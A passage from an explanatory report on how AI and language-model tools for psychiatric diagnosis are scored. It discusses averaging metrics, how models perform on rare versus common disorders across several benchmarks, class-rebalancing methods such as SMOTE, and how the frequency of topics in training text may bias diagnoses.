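That difference is too small to say which is better, especially as some of the figures for GLM-4-Plus are inconsistent. The lenient-scoring table lists its sensitivity for developmental disorders as 50%, but another table shows that it got six of the eight cases right, which is 75%.

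Counting the empty categories also exaggerates the effect of the rarest condition. Huang and colleagues recalculated the macro average without developmental disorders, whose eight cases made it unstable, and GPT-4.0's score rose from 0.655 to 0.821. The new figure correctly averages the remaining nine scores, but the original also counted the empty categories. Without them, the original would have been 0.786, so leaving out developmental disorders adds only 0.035. The other 0.131 of the rise comes from no longer counting the empty categories.

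A wrong answer should lower a model's score, and it already does, because the macro average includes it as a missed case in the patient's true category. Adding a category with no true cases penalises the same error again, and heavily. Going from 10 categories to 11 would cut GPT-4.0's macro F1 from 0.786 to 0.715, even if the extra category came from a single answer out of 9,923.

Other medical research has also had problems with macro F1. Edin and colleagues report that earlier work on medical coding calculated it "sub-optimally" and that their correction doubled the score.

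### Choosing an average

A hospital that wants to know how many patients a tool will classify correctly needs an average weighted by the number of cases. For this purpose, accuracy is easier to interpret than weighted F1. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1, which can rise when a tool makes an additional error.

The weights should match the mix of diagnoses among the hospital's own patients. Under lenient scoring, GPT-4.0 correctly diagnosed 88% of the Chinese inpatients. If half of a service's patients had behavioural disorders and the rest had the same mix of other diagnoses as in the study, that figure would fall to about 74%, assuming that the model's sensitivity for each diagnosis stayed the same.

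A macro average is better for checking that a tool works for every condition on the list. Macro sensitivity extends balanced accuracy to many conditions. In the Chinese study, a tool that answered "mood disorder" for every patient would be right 37% of the time under lenient scoring, but its macro sensitivity would be 10%.

*MedTric*, a paper on scoring diagnostic software, favours macro averages over micro averages in medicine because rare diseases are often the most concerning. It adds that a macro average can look too good if the most common condition matters most. A tool that did well on nine rare disorders but missed most cases of depression could have a high macro average and still be of little use to a family doctor.

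Equal weighting also lets a few patients strongly affect the score. In the Chinese study, each patient with a developmental disorder counts as much towards macro sensitivity as 456 patients with mood disorders. Macro sensitivity, calculated from the numbers of correct and partially correct answers, was 84% for GPT-4.0 and 77% for GLM-4-Plus. The two patients with developmental disorders whom GLM-4-Plus misdiagnosed account for 2.5 percentage points of that gap.

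The pooled score also depends on how researchers divide up the diagnoses. If they split mood disorders into depression and bipolar disorder, a macro average would count mood disorders twice instead of once, even if the patients and the tool's answers stayed the same.

A macro average can still hide large differences between conditions. Opitz describes a contest in which 37 systems classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral. One joint winner had a macro sensitivity of 68.1%, but its sensitivity ranged from 51% to 88% across the three classes. The fifth-placed system averaged 66.9%, with a range of only 64% to 70%. GPT-4.0's 84% covers an even wider range, from 58% for behavioural disorders to 100% for developmental disorders.

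## Are AI models really worse at recognising rare conditions?

Part of the gap between common and rare conditions in published results comes from how the metrics are calculated. A tool's PPV and F1 are lower for a rarer condition even if it recognises both equally well. Sensitivity is not affected by prevalence in this way, so it gives a fairer comparison.

On this measure, LLMs do badly on some rare conditions but well on others, and they often have trouble with depression. How closely a condition resembles others seems to matter more than how rare it is.

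### Rare conditions that models recognise well

Sun and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on MentalDx Bench, a set of 712 hospital records. Psychiatrists had diagnosed each patient with one of 76 ICD-11 disorders, which fall into 16 broad categories. The table shows how often two of the models named the exact disorder in eight of those categories. The case counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

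| Category | Cases | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood disorders | 97 | 40% | 38% |
| Neurocognitive disorders, such as dementia | 87 | 49% | 48% |
| Anxiety disorders | 72 | 89% | 67% |
| Schizophrenia and related disorders | 64 | 34% | 41% |
| Obsessive-compulsive and related disorders | 40 | 88% | 85% |
| Eating disorders | 35 | 86% | 91% |
| Bodily distress disorders | 20 | 15% | 5% |
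| Personality disorders | 13 | 23% | 31% |

Eating disorders are much rarer than mood disorders in the population, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the exact disorder for 30 of the 35 patients with eating disorders and 39 of the 97 with mood disorders. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% confidence intervals (71% to 94% and 31% to 50%) don't overlap.

How the test divides up the diagnoses probably explains part of the gap. Sun and colleagues tried to include a similar number of cases of each disorder, about nine on average. At that rate, the 97 mood cases would cover about ten disorders and the 35 eating disorder cases about four. A model that recognises the broad category therefore has more disorders to choose between when the case is a mood disorder. The low score means that models struggle to name the exact mood disorder, not that they fail to notice that a patient is depressed.

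LLMs also recognised depression poorly in simulated interviews. In *Trustworthy AI Psychotherapy* (Ozgun, Donatelli and colleagues, 2025), one LLM asked the 23 questions of a DSM-5 screening questionnaire, a second answered as a client with one of ten conditions, and a third diagnosed the client from the transcript. The researchers ran 2,000 conversations with each of four models. F1 was 37% to 68% for depression, compared with 77% to 96% for obsessive-compulsive disorder and 88% to 99% for PTSD. In all four models, only adjustment disorder, an excessive reaction to a stressful event, scored lower than depression.

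F1 counts false alarms as well as missed cases, and the models often diagnosed depression in clients with adjustment disorder or substance abuse. If depression and adjustment disorder were equally common, and a model diagnosed depression in every client with either condition, its sensitivity for depression would be 100% but its F1 would be 67%. The low scores for depression may therefore come partly from the models overusing the diagnosis. The clients were also simulated from written profiles, which may have made conditions with distinctive symptoms easier to spot than in real people.

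A model can raise its sensitivity by giving a diagnosis more readily, so the best comparison holds specificity constant. A study by Hansen, Bernstorff and colleagues (2025) came close to this. According to Epocrates, they used the health records of 24,449 psychiatric patients to predict who would be diagnosed with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder within five years. Specificity was about 96% for both conditions, but sensitivity was 19.4% for schizophrenia and 9.9% for bipolar disorder. The AUROC was 0.80 for schizophrenia and 0.62 for bipolar disorder (Medical Dialogues' *Machine Learning Model Predicts Schizophrenia More Accurately Than Bipolar Disorder*).

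The PPVs were 10.8% for schizophrenia and 8.4% for bipolar disorder. Together with the other figures, these imply that about 2.3% of the test set were later diagnosed with schizophrenia and about 3.4% with bipolar disorder, so the model was better at predicting the rarer outcome. However, forecasting a diagnosis is a different task from recognising a condition that a patient already has.

Older types of classifiers have also done well on rare conditions. Morgado cites accuracies above 90% for anorexia nervosa and bulimia nervosa, as well as for major depression. Those figures come from internal tests and may not hold elsewhere.

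### How small samples distort the ranking

The clearest sign that AI models do worse on rare diagnoses comes from a benchmark called Safe-Psych. In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) used it to test nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Two psychiatrists diagnosed each patient from the anonymised note, and a third settled disagreements. The models were about 75% accurate for bipolar disorder and schizophrenia but less than 10% accurate for the worst categories, which included manic episodes and disorders caused by using several drugs.

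Presacan and colleagues suggest that accuracy is higher for diagnoses that are more frequent or more clinically obvious. They also warn that some of the categories with the lowest accuracy had very few cases. A model with 60% sensitivity for every diagnosis would miss all the cases in a three-case category about 6% of the time (0.4³). Across ten such categories, it would have a 48% chance of missing every case in at least one.

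Chance would push small categories to the top of the ranking as well as the bottom. Four of the six best categories were among the most frequent diagnoses, so chance may not be the whole explanation. But bipolar disorder ranked near the top even though it was not on the researchers' list of the most frequent diagnoses, and unspecified dementia, one of the three most frequent, was not in the top six.

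The low score for manic episodes may also have little to do with recognising mania. ICD-10 has one code for a single manic episode and another for bipolar disorder. A model that classifies a patient's first manic episode as bipolar disorder has detected the mania, but its answer still counts as an error.

The selection of notes limits what Safe-Psych can show about rare conditions. The researchers started with more than 100,000 notes, kept adult psychiatric admissions and dropped those whose admission and discharge diagnoses were inconsistent. About 6,000 of the remaining notes contained both a psychiatric and a psychological examination. They sorted these by length, took the first 1,100 and removed cases unusual enough to identify a patient. These steps probably removed many of the hardest cases and some of the rarest.

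Accuracy in this study also differs from sensitivity because it covers only the patients a model diagnosed. In one version of the test, the models could decline to give a diagnosis. GPT-5.4 declined for 14% of the patients whose notes contained enough information, and it chose the right ICD-10 category for 60% of the rest. If refusals count as misses, its sensitivity across all diagnoses was about 51%. Mistral 3.1, a smaller model, had a similar accuracy of 54% but declined for 58% of these patients, so its sensitivity was only about 22%. If a model declines more often when a patient's notes suggest an unfamiliar condition, its accuracy for that condition will look better than its sensitivity.

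### When psychiatrists disagree

A model can also score badly because the reference diagnosis is unreliable. To measure how often their two psychiatrists agreed on each diagnosis, Presacan and colleagues divided the number of patients who received it from both by the number who received it from at least one. The table lists the diagnoses from most to least frequent.

| Diagnosis | Agreement |
|---|---|
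| Recurrent depression, moderate | 92% |
| Paranoid schizophrenia | 69% |
| Unspecified dementia | 63% |
| Depressive episode, moderate | 91% |
| Mood disorder with a physical cause | 75% |
| Unspecified acute psychosis | 37% |
| Mild intellectual disability with behavioural problems | 50% |
| Alcohol dependence | 69% |
| Recurrent depression, severe, without psychosis | 91% |
| Depressive episode, severe, without psychosis | 100% |
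| Unspecified personality or behavioural disorder with a physical cause | 39% |

These figures provide a benchmark for judging a model. If we treat one psychiatrist's diagnoses as the reference standard and score the other's against them, the second psychiatrist's F1 is 0.96 for moderate recurrent depression and 0.54 for unspecified acute psychosis. A model with an F1 of 0.54 for acute psychosis would therefore be doing about as well as a psychiatrist.

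This measure of agreement also depends on prevalence, because it ignores the patients to whom neither psychiatrist gave the diagnosis. Suppose two psychiatrists each recognise 90% of true cases and wrongly give the diagnosis to 1% of other patients, and their errors are independent. Among 1,000 patients with 300 true cases, their agreement would be 78%. With only 20 true cases and the same error rates, it would be 41%.

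That arithmetic does not explain the pattern in the table. Acute psychosis was more frequent than severe depressive episodes, but the psychiatrists agreed on it far less. This broad diagnosis covers psychosis that starts suddenly and passes quickly, and a single hospital note may not show how long the symptoms lasted.

Unreliable diagnoses probably lower the models' scores somewhat. Presacan and colleagues found that models were less accurate on cases where the two psychiatrists disagreed. But the models also made errors of their own. The psychiatrists agreed on the broad diagnostic group, such as mood disorders, for 89.5% of patients, and GPT-5.4 got the group right for 86% of those it diagnosed. For narrower categories, such as recurrent depression, the psychiatrists agreed on 81%, while GPT-5.4 was right only 60% of the time.

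MentalDx Bench supports the same conclusion. Its psychiatrists agreed well on the diagnoses, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.8, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Sun and colleagues also left out patients with ambiguous diagnoses or more than one disorder. The best general-purpose models still misidentified the specific mood disorder more than half the time.

### Telling similar conditions apart

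Models are much better at choosing a broad category than at separating the disorders within it. On MentalDx Bench, Qwen3-Max chose the right broad category for 83% of patients, the best result of the 18 existing models, but named the exact disorder for only 53%. Sun and colleagues then tuned a much smaller model to work through the alternative diagnoses step by step. It scored 84% on broad categories and 70% on exact disorders. Almost all of its advantage over Qwen3-Max was in separating similar disorders, so the records must already have contained much of the information needed to tell them apart.

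*MENTALBENCH* (2026) can test this idea without class imbalance affecting the results. Three LLMs wrote its fictional cases to fit psychiatrist-checked rules based on the DSM-5. The two simpler tasks each have the same number of cases for all 23 disorders, 75 per disorder in one and 150 in the other, so differences in results between disorders cannot come from how many cases each has.

In the first task, the model reads a clear medical chart and chooses from four diagnoses. The second replaces the chart with a patient's own account, which is less organised and leaves things out. The other two tasks use pairs of disorders with overlapping symptoms, and the model may choose more than one answer. One omits the detail that would separate the pair, so the correct answer is both diagnoses. The other includes that detail, so only one diagnosis is correct.

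For example, one patient is a nurse with low mood who believes they have a special gift and smells an odour nobody else notices. The correct diagnosis is schizophrenia if the belief and the odour continue when the nurse's mood improves, and depression with psychotic features if they disappear.

| Model | Chart | Patient's account | Overlapping disorders, two correct answers | Overlapping disorders, one correct answer |
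|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 90% | 22% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 91% | 15% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 88% | 35% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 85% | 84% | 54% | 29% |

When patients' accounts replaced the charts, accuracy fell by an average of about 11 points for smaller models and about 4 for larger ones. The drop varied by disorder and was sharp for five: hyperactive ADHD, delusional disorder, schizophrenia and two types of schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with episodes of depression or mania.

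To distinguish schizoaffective disorder from depression with psychotic features, a clinician has to know whether the psychosis lasted at least two weeks without a mood episode. If the patient's account leaves out the timing, even an expert may be unable to choose between the two diagnoses. The researchers say in one place that these accounts keep the minimum evidence for the diagnosis and in another that they fall below diagnostic thresholds. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from cases with too little information.

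The models' mistakes on overlapping disorders followed the same pattern. They mixed up schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and bipolar disorder with psychotic features. They also confused major depression with both bipolar disorder and adjustment disorder. Persistent depressive disorder was especially hard, probably because it differs from major depression mainly in how long the symptoms last. Several of these mistakes involve major depression, one of the most common psychiatric disorders.

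#### Naming too many diagnoses, or too few

The scores in the last two columns are also low because an answer counted as correct only if it contained every right diagnosis and no others. When there was one correct diagnosis, Qwen 3 235B included it 96% of the time but usually added a wrong one, so it scored 29%. The researchers call this over-diagnosis, and it was most common among models with openly available weights.

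Commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often made the opposite mistake of under-diagnosis, naming only one diagnosis when two fitted the evidence.

All the models tested did well on cases with a single correct answer when told to choose only one. Much of the difficulty was therefore in deciding how many diagnoses to give, so a low score on these tasks does not necessarily mean that a model failed to recognise the condition.

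### Is there still an effect of rarity?

*MENTALBENCH* suggests another reason for the sharp drop in the five disorders, which is that earlier computational studies and benchmarks have rarely covered such disorders. The paper calls them "underrepresented", but this doesn't mean they are rare in the population. Specific phobia, for instance, is common, but the paper includes it among the conditions that often lack a benchmark.

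The neglected conditions also only partly overlap with those the models recognised poorly. Binge-eating disorder and specific phobia are on the researchers' list of neglected conditions but not among the five disorders where performance dropped sharply. Hyperactive ADHD is among the five, although several earlier datasets covered ADHD.

Some conditions, such as schizoaffective disorder, are both rare and easy to mistake for something else, so it is hard to tell which property causes a model's errors. The most useful comparisons are therefore with conditions that have only one of the two. Eating disorders are rare but have distinctive symptoms, and the best models usually identify them. Depression is common but overlaps with many other diagnoses, and the same models often get the exact diagnosis wrong. Both results suggest that resemblance to other conditions affects accuracy more than rarity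 does.

Stronger models have also improved most on conditions with distinctive symptoms. On MentalDx Bench, the small model Qwen2.5-7B named the exact disorder for 17% of patients with eating disorders and 12% of those with mood disorders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 86% and 40%. The small model may have lacked enough information about eating disorders, which a larger model can overcome. More information about mood disorders helps less if the patient's record does not clearly separate one from another.

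MentalDx Bench and *MENTALBENCH* may still underestimate the effect of rarity, because they give the model a list of possible diagnoses. A model can pick a rare disorder from a list even if it would never have suggested it without one. In Safe-Psych, the model had to supply its own diagnosis, and some of the categories with the worst results were rare. The model also had to supply its own diagnosis in the test on Chinese hospital records, but sensitivity was not consistently lower in the smaller categories.

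A direct test would run the same models on the same patients, once with a list of diagnoses and once without, and include enough cases of each rare condition to measure sensitivity properly. It would also need newer models, because the most recent in any of these studies are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. There do not yet seem to be comparable results by diagnosis for the stronger models released in the second half of 2026.

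## How does training data tilt a model towards common diagnoses?

Training data can make a model favour common diagnoses in two ways. A classifier trained on labelled patients learns how common each diagnosis was among them. This effect is easy to calculate, and developers can correct for it. An LLM learns mostly from ordinary text, which mentions some disorders far more often than others. The effect of this is harder to measure, and there is little direct evidence about it in psychiatry.

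### Learning from labelled patients

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on 3,000 patients with major depression and 100 with schizoaffective disorder. One combination of symptoms, such as low mood, poor sleep and suspicion of other people, occurs in 10% of each group. The training data therefore include 300 patients with depression and 10 with schizoaffective disorder whom the classifier cannot distinguish.

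Most classifiers learn by adjusting their probabilities until the average error on the training patients is as small as possible. If the classifier gives everyone with this symptom picture a probability p of depression, the average squared error is:

error = (300/310) × (1 − p)² + (10/310) × p²

This error is smallest when p is 300/310, or 97%. The logarithmic error that many classifiers use is smallest at the same value. The symptoms favour neither diagnosis, so the 97% comes entirely from the 30-to-1 ratio of patients.

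A classifier that outputs only the most probable diagnosis would output "depression" for all 310 patients and miss all 10 with schizoaffective disorder. It would still output "depression" if the symptoms were ten times as likely in schizoaffective disorder as in depression, because the odds would be 3 to 1 in favour of depression. The output would change only if the symptoms were more than 30 times as likely in schizoaffective disorder.

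The same thing happens with yes-or-no predictions. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which 1% of people had the outcome. When the models flagged anyone with a predicted risk above 50%, the typical model had 0% sensitivity and 100% specificity.

#### When "depression" is the best answer

If the hospital's future patients resemble its past ones and both kinds of error are equally bad, "depression" is the best answer for this set of symptoms and will be right 97% of the time.

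The model's answer may be a poor one in a different clinic. In a psychosis service that sees equal numbers of patients with the two disorders, someone with the same combination of symptoms has a 50% chance of each, if that combination is still equally common in both disorders. The prevalence correction described earlier gives this result.

"Depression" may also be a poor answer if some errors do more harm than others. A 3% chance of schizoaffective disorder, or odds of about 1 to 30, could justify a few more questions about when the psychotic symptoms occur. The questions are worthwhile if missing a case does more than about 30 times as much harm as asking them unnecessarily. The clinic can account for this by lowering its cutoff for schizoaffective disorder, without changing the classifier's probabilities.

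Rare conditions can also have too few cases to learn from, which is a separate problem from imbalance. A hundred patients may not show all the ways schizoaffective disorder can present. Discarding 2,900 of the depressed patients would balance the dataset but teach the classifier nothing more about schizoaffective disorder.

### How rebalancing works

Developers often try to fix class imbalance by making the diagnoses count equally during training. There are four common methods:

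- Reweighting multiplies the error on each rare case. With a weight of 30, the 10 schizoaffective patients in the example count as much as the 300 depressed ones.
- Undersampling discards common cases at random, here until 100 depressed patients remain.
- Oversampling draws rare cases at random, with repeats, until there are 3,000. Each schizoaffective patient then appears about 30 times.
- SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique, invents new rare cases that resemble the real ones.

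SMOTE creates each new case as follows:

1. Take a real patient with the rare diagnosis, for example one who scores 6 for low mood and 4 for psychosis.
2. Find the patients with the same diagnosis whose scores are most similar, often the nearest five.
3. Pick one of them, for example a patient who scores 8 and 8, and calculate the differences, here 2 and 4.
4. Multiply the differences by a random number between 0 and 1. With 0.25, they become 0.5 and 1.
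5. Add the results to the first patient's scores. The synthetic patient scores 6.5 for low mood and 5 for psychosis.

Each synthetic patient therefore lies on a line between two real ones. This gives the classifier more variety than exact copies would, but no information about kinds of patient missing from the original sample. The method works best with continuous scores. If one patient hears voices and the other does not, the synthetic patient might have a value of 0.25 for hearing voices. Developers have to round such values or avoid them by using a modified version of SMOTE.

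For the symptoms in the example, all four methods push the classifier's estimated probability of schizoaffective disorder towards 50%, although the true probability at the hospital that supplied the data is 3%.

### What rebalancing does to a model's probabilities

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE on data from 3,369 women with a tumour in or near an ovary, 20% of whom had cancer. They built logistic regression models, which calculate a probability from a weighted sum of a patient's features. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without rebalancing, so rebalancing did not help the models separate cancers from benign tumours.

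Rebalancing did change who the models flagged. At a 50% cutoff, the standard model trained on the original data had 31% sensitivity and 96% specificity. After rebalancing, sensitivity was around 70% and specificity around 75%. Lowering the original model's cutoff to 19.2%, the share of cancers in the training data, had much the same effect.

The difference was that the rebalanced models overstated the odds of cancer by a factor of roughly 3.7 to 4.5. A factor of about 4.2 is expected, because the training data had 4.2 benign tumours for every cancer and rebalancing made the two equally common. Using these models to refer every woman with a predicted risk above 30% would have produced a lower net benefit than referring nobody.

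The distortion is larger for rarer outcomes. In simulations where 1% of people had the outcome, rebalancing typically inflated the predicted odds at least 90-fold, enough to turn a true risk of 1% into a predicted risk of about 48%. Rebalancing did not systematically improve the AUROC in any of the 24 simulated scenarios, and undersampling often lowered it. Shifting all the predicted log-odds by the same amount afterwards corrected the average risk. But SMOTE, and to a lesser extent oversampling, also made the probabilities too extreme, which this shift cannot fix.

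*Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction* describes logistic regression as biased towards the majority class. But in van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, the average predicted risk was almost exactly right without rebalancing. The bias appeared only when a 50% cutoff turned the probabilities into yes-or-no answers. The birth weight paper reports that resampling raised sensitivity in several simulation studies, often while inflating the predicted risks, and that moving the cutoff sometimes works just as well.

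Van den Goorbergh and colleagues studied only logistic regression, and the evidence for other algorithms is more mixed. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a paper on deaths after heart surgery, cites work by Welvaars and colleagues in which resampling could raise the apparent discrimination of some machine-learning models, but those models often overpredicted risk too. The paper also cites a review that found resampling's effects varied with context.

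### The case for rebalancing

Rebalancing makes more sense when nobody will use the model's probabilities. In *An open dataset and machine learning algorithms for Niacin Skin-Flushing Response*, Lyu, Goperma and colleagues (2025) used SMOTE in a psychiatric screening test that measures how much a form of niacin reddens the skin. The reaction tends to be weaker in people with schizophrenia, depression or bipolar disorder.

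The study's dataset had 60 healthy people and 20 with each disorder, so each comparison with healthy people had a 3-to-1 imbalance. The study used a support vector machine, which in its basic form draws a boundary between two groups without giving probabilities. Moving the boundary towards the healthy group can be reasonable if the aim is high balanced accuracy, the score the researchers chose to optimise. Sensitivity was 60% to 65% and specificity 75% to 88%.

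Lyu and colleagues applied SMOTE only to the training patients in each round of testing. If they had created synthetic patients before setting the test patients aside, some of the training data would have been blends of people in the test set, and the results would have looked too good. Even so, each round had only about 16 real patients with a given disorder to train on, and SMOTE would have had to create about 32 synthetic ones to match the size of the healthy group.

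*Beyond classification metrics* (Shao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) compared eight approaches on three sets of student mental health surveys. One left the data unchanged, and the others included random oversampling, SMOTE and neural networks that generate artificial survey answers. Across 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, the approaches did not differ significantly in macro F1 (p = 0.17).

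Some methods did better on particular datasets. On the smallest, with 682 people, the researchers' own generator raised F1 from 0.785 to 0.814. On 26,459 answers to the DASS-42 questionnaire, variants of SMOTE did best with neural networks, with an F1 above 0.99. That score may reflect an easy task, because the DASS-42 defines severity by adding up a person's answers, and a model given those answers can learn to do the same.

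Shao and colleagues recommend SMOTE and related methods for training classifiers. Their results only weakly support using these methods for rare disorders, because the largest imbalance in their data was 3.6 to 1. They compared eight approaches but did not test simply moving the cutoff, and none of their four classification scores measures calibration.

A developer who wants probabilities should therefore usually start with the original data and choose a suitable cutoff. Rebalancing is worth trying if it improves discrimination on untouched test data, but the developer then has to recalibrate the model.

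### Which disorders have labelled data

Rebalancing cannot help with a diagnosis that is missing from the dataset. Many psychiatric classifiers learn from social media posts, because medical records are private and expert labels are scarce. According to *MENTALBENCH*, earlier datasets concentrate on major depression, generalised anxiety and PTSD. SMHD, a large social media dataset from 2018, covers more conditions, including bipolar disorder, schizophrenia and eating disorders, but has no separate label for schizoaffective disorder.

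The labels in SMHD come from users' own statements about their diagnoses, so a classifier trained on this dataset learns how common each condition is among people who choose to write about having it. Those proportions may be very different from the ones in a clinic or the general population.

The choice of data also limits which conditions researchers test. Hanafi, Saad and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses*, evaluated 33 LLMs on social media posts. They considered various disorders but chose depression, suicide risk and stress, partly because these are common and because good datasets were available. They avoided self-reported diagnoses, which they considered unreliable.

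New data may be hard to get. Hanafi and colleagues note that Reddit and X began charging substantial fees for access to their data in 2023, and that researchers can no longer share SMHD because of updated terms of service.

Training an LLM further on social media data does not guarantee that it will recognise disorders well. The larger version of MentaLLaMA, which was trained on several such datasets, scored 52% on *MENTALBENCH*'s clear medical charts, while Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller general-purpose model, scored 85%. *MENTALBENCH* attributes MentaLLaMA's low score to the older model it was built on, so the result does not show that the social media data did harm.

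### Facts that appear in few documents

LLMs get most of their knowledge from predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. This text contains much more information about some subjects than others, and it has no fixed set of diagnostic labels to rebalance.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) took general-knowledge quiz questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each one, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

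Harder questions probably don't explain why the models did worse on rarer facts, since people who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

Kandpal and colleagues then trained two smaller models, one on a full dataset and one on the same dataset without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the full dataset. This is good evidence that the documents caused the better answers, at least for simple facts.

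The number of training documents that name a disorder may be a poor guide to how accurately a model answers questions about it. When a question's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning only one of them no longer predicted accuracy. A thousand pages that name schizoaffective disorder might help a model very little if none explains the two-week rule that separates it from depression with psychotic features.

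Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) found a similar link in medicine. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, they tested LLMs on 100 abbreviations from hospital notes, and models did better on abbreviations that appeared more often in their training text. Larger models also did better overall, with accuracy rising from 54% for the smallest version of LLaMA to 71% for the largest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older commercial model, reached 96%.

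That last result suggests that rare terms may be much less of a problem for today's best models. But an abbreviation is easier to learn than a diagnostic distinction. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review by Shah and Kathrotia (2026), concludes that larger models still fail on rarely mentioned knowledge and that these failures are poorly understood.

Giving a model the missing information may be easier than training it on more text. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a search system first retrieved a useful document, a model's accuracy depended less on how many relevant documents it had seen in training. In psychiatry, this could mean supplying the diagnostic criteria along with the patient's record.

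### A preference for probable wording

An LLM may also favour a common diagnosis over a rare one because the common one's name is more probable text, even if the model has learned the criteria for both. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of effect in tasks where probability should not matter. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When it reversed the order of a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

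The probability of the question's wording mattered less than the probability of the answer. When GPT-4 had to encode a sentence, it was right 21% of the time for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones. If diagnosis works the same way, an unusual answer may be a bigger obstacle than an unusual description of symptoms.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that experiments have found the effect of answer probability across a range of LLMs and tasks. The size of the effect in GPT-4 does not reliably predict its size in newer models, which are much better at such puzzles.

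When the symptoms leave room for doubt, a common diagnosis is more likely to be correct than a rare one, which is another way psychiatric diagnosis differs from decoding a cipher. A preference for "major depressive disorder" is an error only if it is stronger than the evidence and the local prevalence justify. Detecting that error from a model's wrong answers would also require knowing how common each disorder was among the patients.

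### Rare in the population or rare in text?

How often people write about a condition can differ greatly from how often people have it. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, counted mentions of diseases near words for demographic groups in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. The table compares some of their counts for men with the share of US men who have each condition.

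| Condition | Men affected, per 10,000 | Mentions near words for men |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 2,610 | 252,795 |
| Mental illness | 1,810 | 514,463 |
| Diabetes | 1,020 | 407,680 |
| Heart attack | 400 | 278,053 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 220 | 32,779 |

Hypertension is more than six times as common as heart attacks among men, yet the text mentions it slightly less often, which may be because heart attacks are dramatic events. The mismatch is larger for the abbreviations that Jia and colleagues studied. "AVSS", a note that a patient has no fever and stable vital signs, appears 10,766 times in a set of hospital discharge notes, but they estimated that only about 12 documents in one large training collection use it in that sense. "GBM", a type of brain tumour, appears 1,824 times in the notes, but they estimated that about 204,000 documents in the collection use it in that sense.

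The same may be true of psychiatric disorders. Anorexia nervosa and schizophrenia are uncommon but appear in many memoirs, news stories and films, while specific phobia is common but may be written about much less. These are guesses, because *Cross-Care* treats mental illness as one condition in its comparison with real prevalence.

#### Do models pick up prevalence from text?

*Cross-Care* also tested whether models had learned which groups of people are most likely to have each disease. It measured the probability each model assigned to sentences stating that patients with a disease usually belong to a particular group. It then ranked the groups by these probabilities and compared the ranking with real prevalence for 15 diseases.

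Models trained only on the Pile showed almost no agreement with real prevalence. They usually showed more agreement with the Pile's own counts, especially for gender, but often ranked a different racial or ethnic group first. Agreement was no higher for diseases that appeared more often in the Pile.

A correct ranking could also be a coincidence. Llama 3 70B correctly ranked women above men for mental illness, even though the Pile mentions it more often near words for men. But the model ranked women first for all 15 diseases, including heart attacks, which are more common in men.

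These results concern differences between groups of people with the same disease. They do not show whether a model estimates that depression is more common than schizoaffective disorder, or whether such an estimate affects its diagnoses. But they suggest that a model's prevalence estimates do not simply reproduce the counts in its training text.

### How to test the effect in psychiatry

The evidence linking text frequency to psychiatric accuracy is so far mostly correlational and indirect. In *MENTALBENCH*, for example, accuracy drops on neglected disorders, but a disorder with few research datasets may still have plenty of text about it on the internet. Models do well on eating disorders, which could be because a lot is written about them or because their symptoms are distinctive.

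Developers rarely disclose the original training data, as *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) notes, which makes it harder to tell how that data tilts a model towards common diagnoses. Researchers could instead use an open model such as OLMo, whose training text is public, and adapt Kandpal and colleagues' experiment on quiz questions.

To test whether training text about a disorder affects how well a model detects it, researchers could first pair disorders that are about equally easy to confuse with others and have similar amounts of text linking them to their diagnostic features. They would choose one disorder from each pair at random and train a model without the documents about the chosen disorders. They would train a comparison model with the same amount of unrelated text removed. Both models would then diagnose the same patients, with enough cases of each disorder to measure sensitivity and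 with specificity held constant. If the first model had lower sensitivity than the comparison model mainly for the disorders whose documents were removed, the missing text would be the likely cause.

Two further tests could show why accuracy fell. The first would give the models the diagnostic criteria along with each case. If this restored their accuracy, they had probably lacked knowledge of the criteria. The second would have the models choose from the same list of diagnoses twice, answering once with the disorder's name and once with an arbitrary code. Better results with codes would suggest that the models had been avoiding improbable names.

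Models small enough to train repeatedly may be too weak to diagnose difficult cases. An alternative that needs less compute would be to train a strong open model further on extra text about a random half of the neglected disorders. This would also answer the more practical question of whether adding text about a rare disorder helps a model recognise it.

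## How does comorbidity change what counts as an error?

A patient with depression can falsely screen positive for bipolar disorder. A tool's correct result can also be counted as an error if the reference standard lists only one of the patient's disorders. Both problems arise often in psychiatry because about as many patients have more than one disorder (comorbidity) as have only one.

### How often disorders occur together

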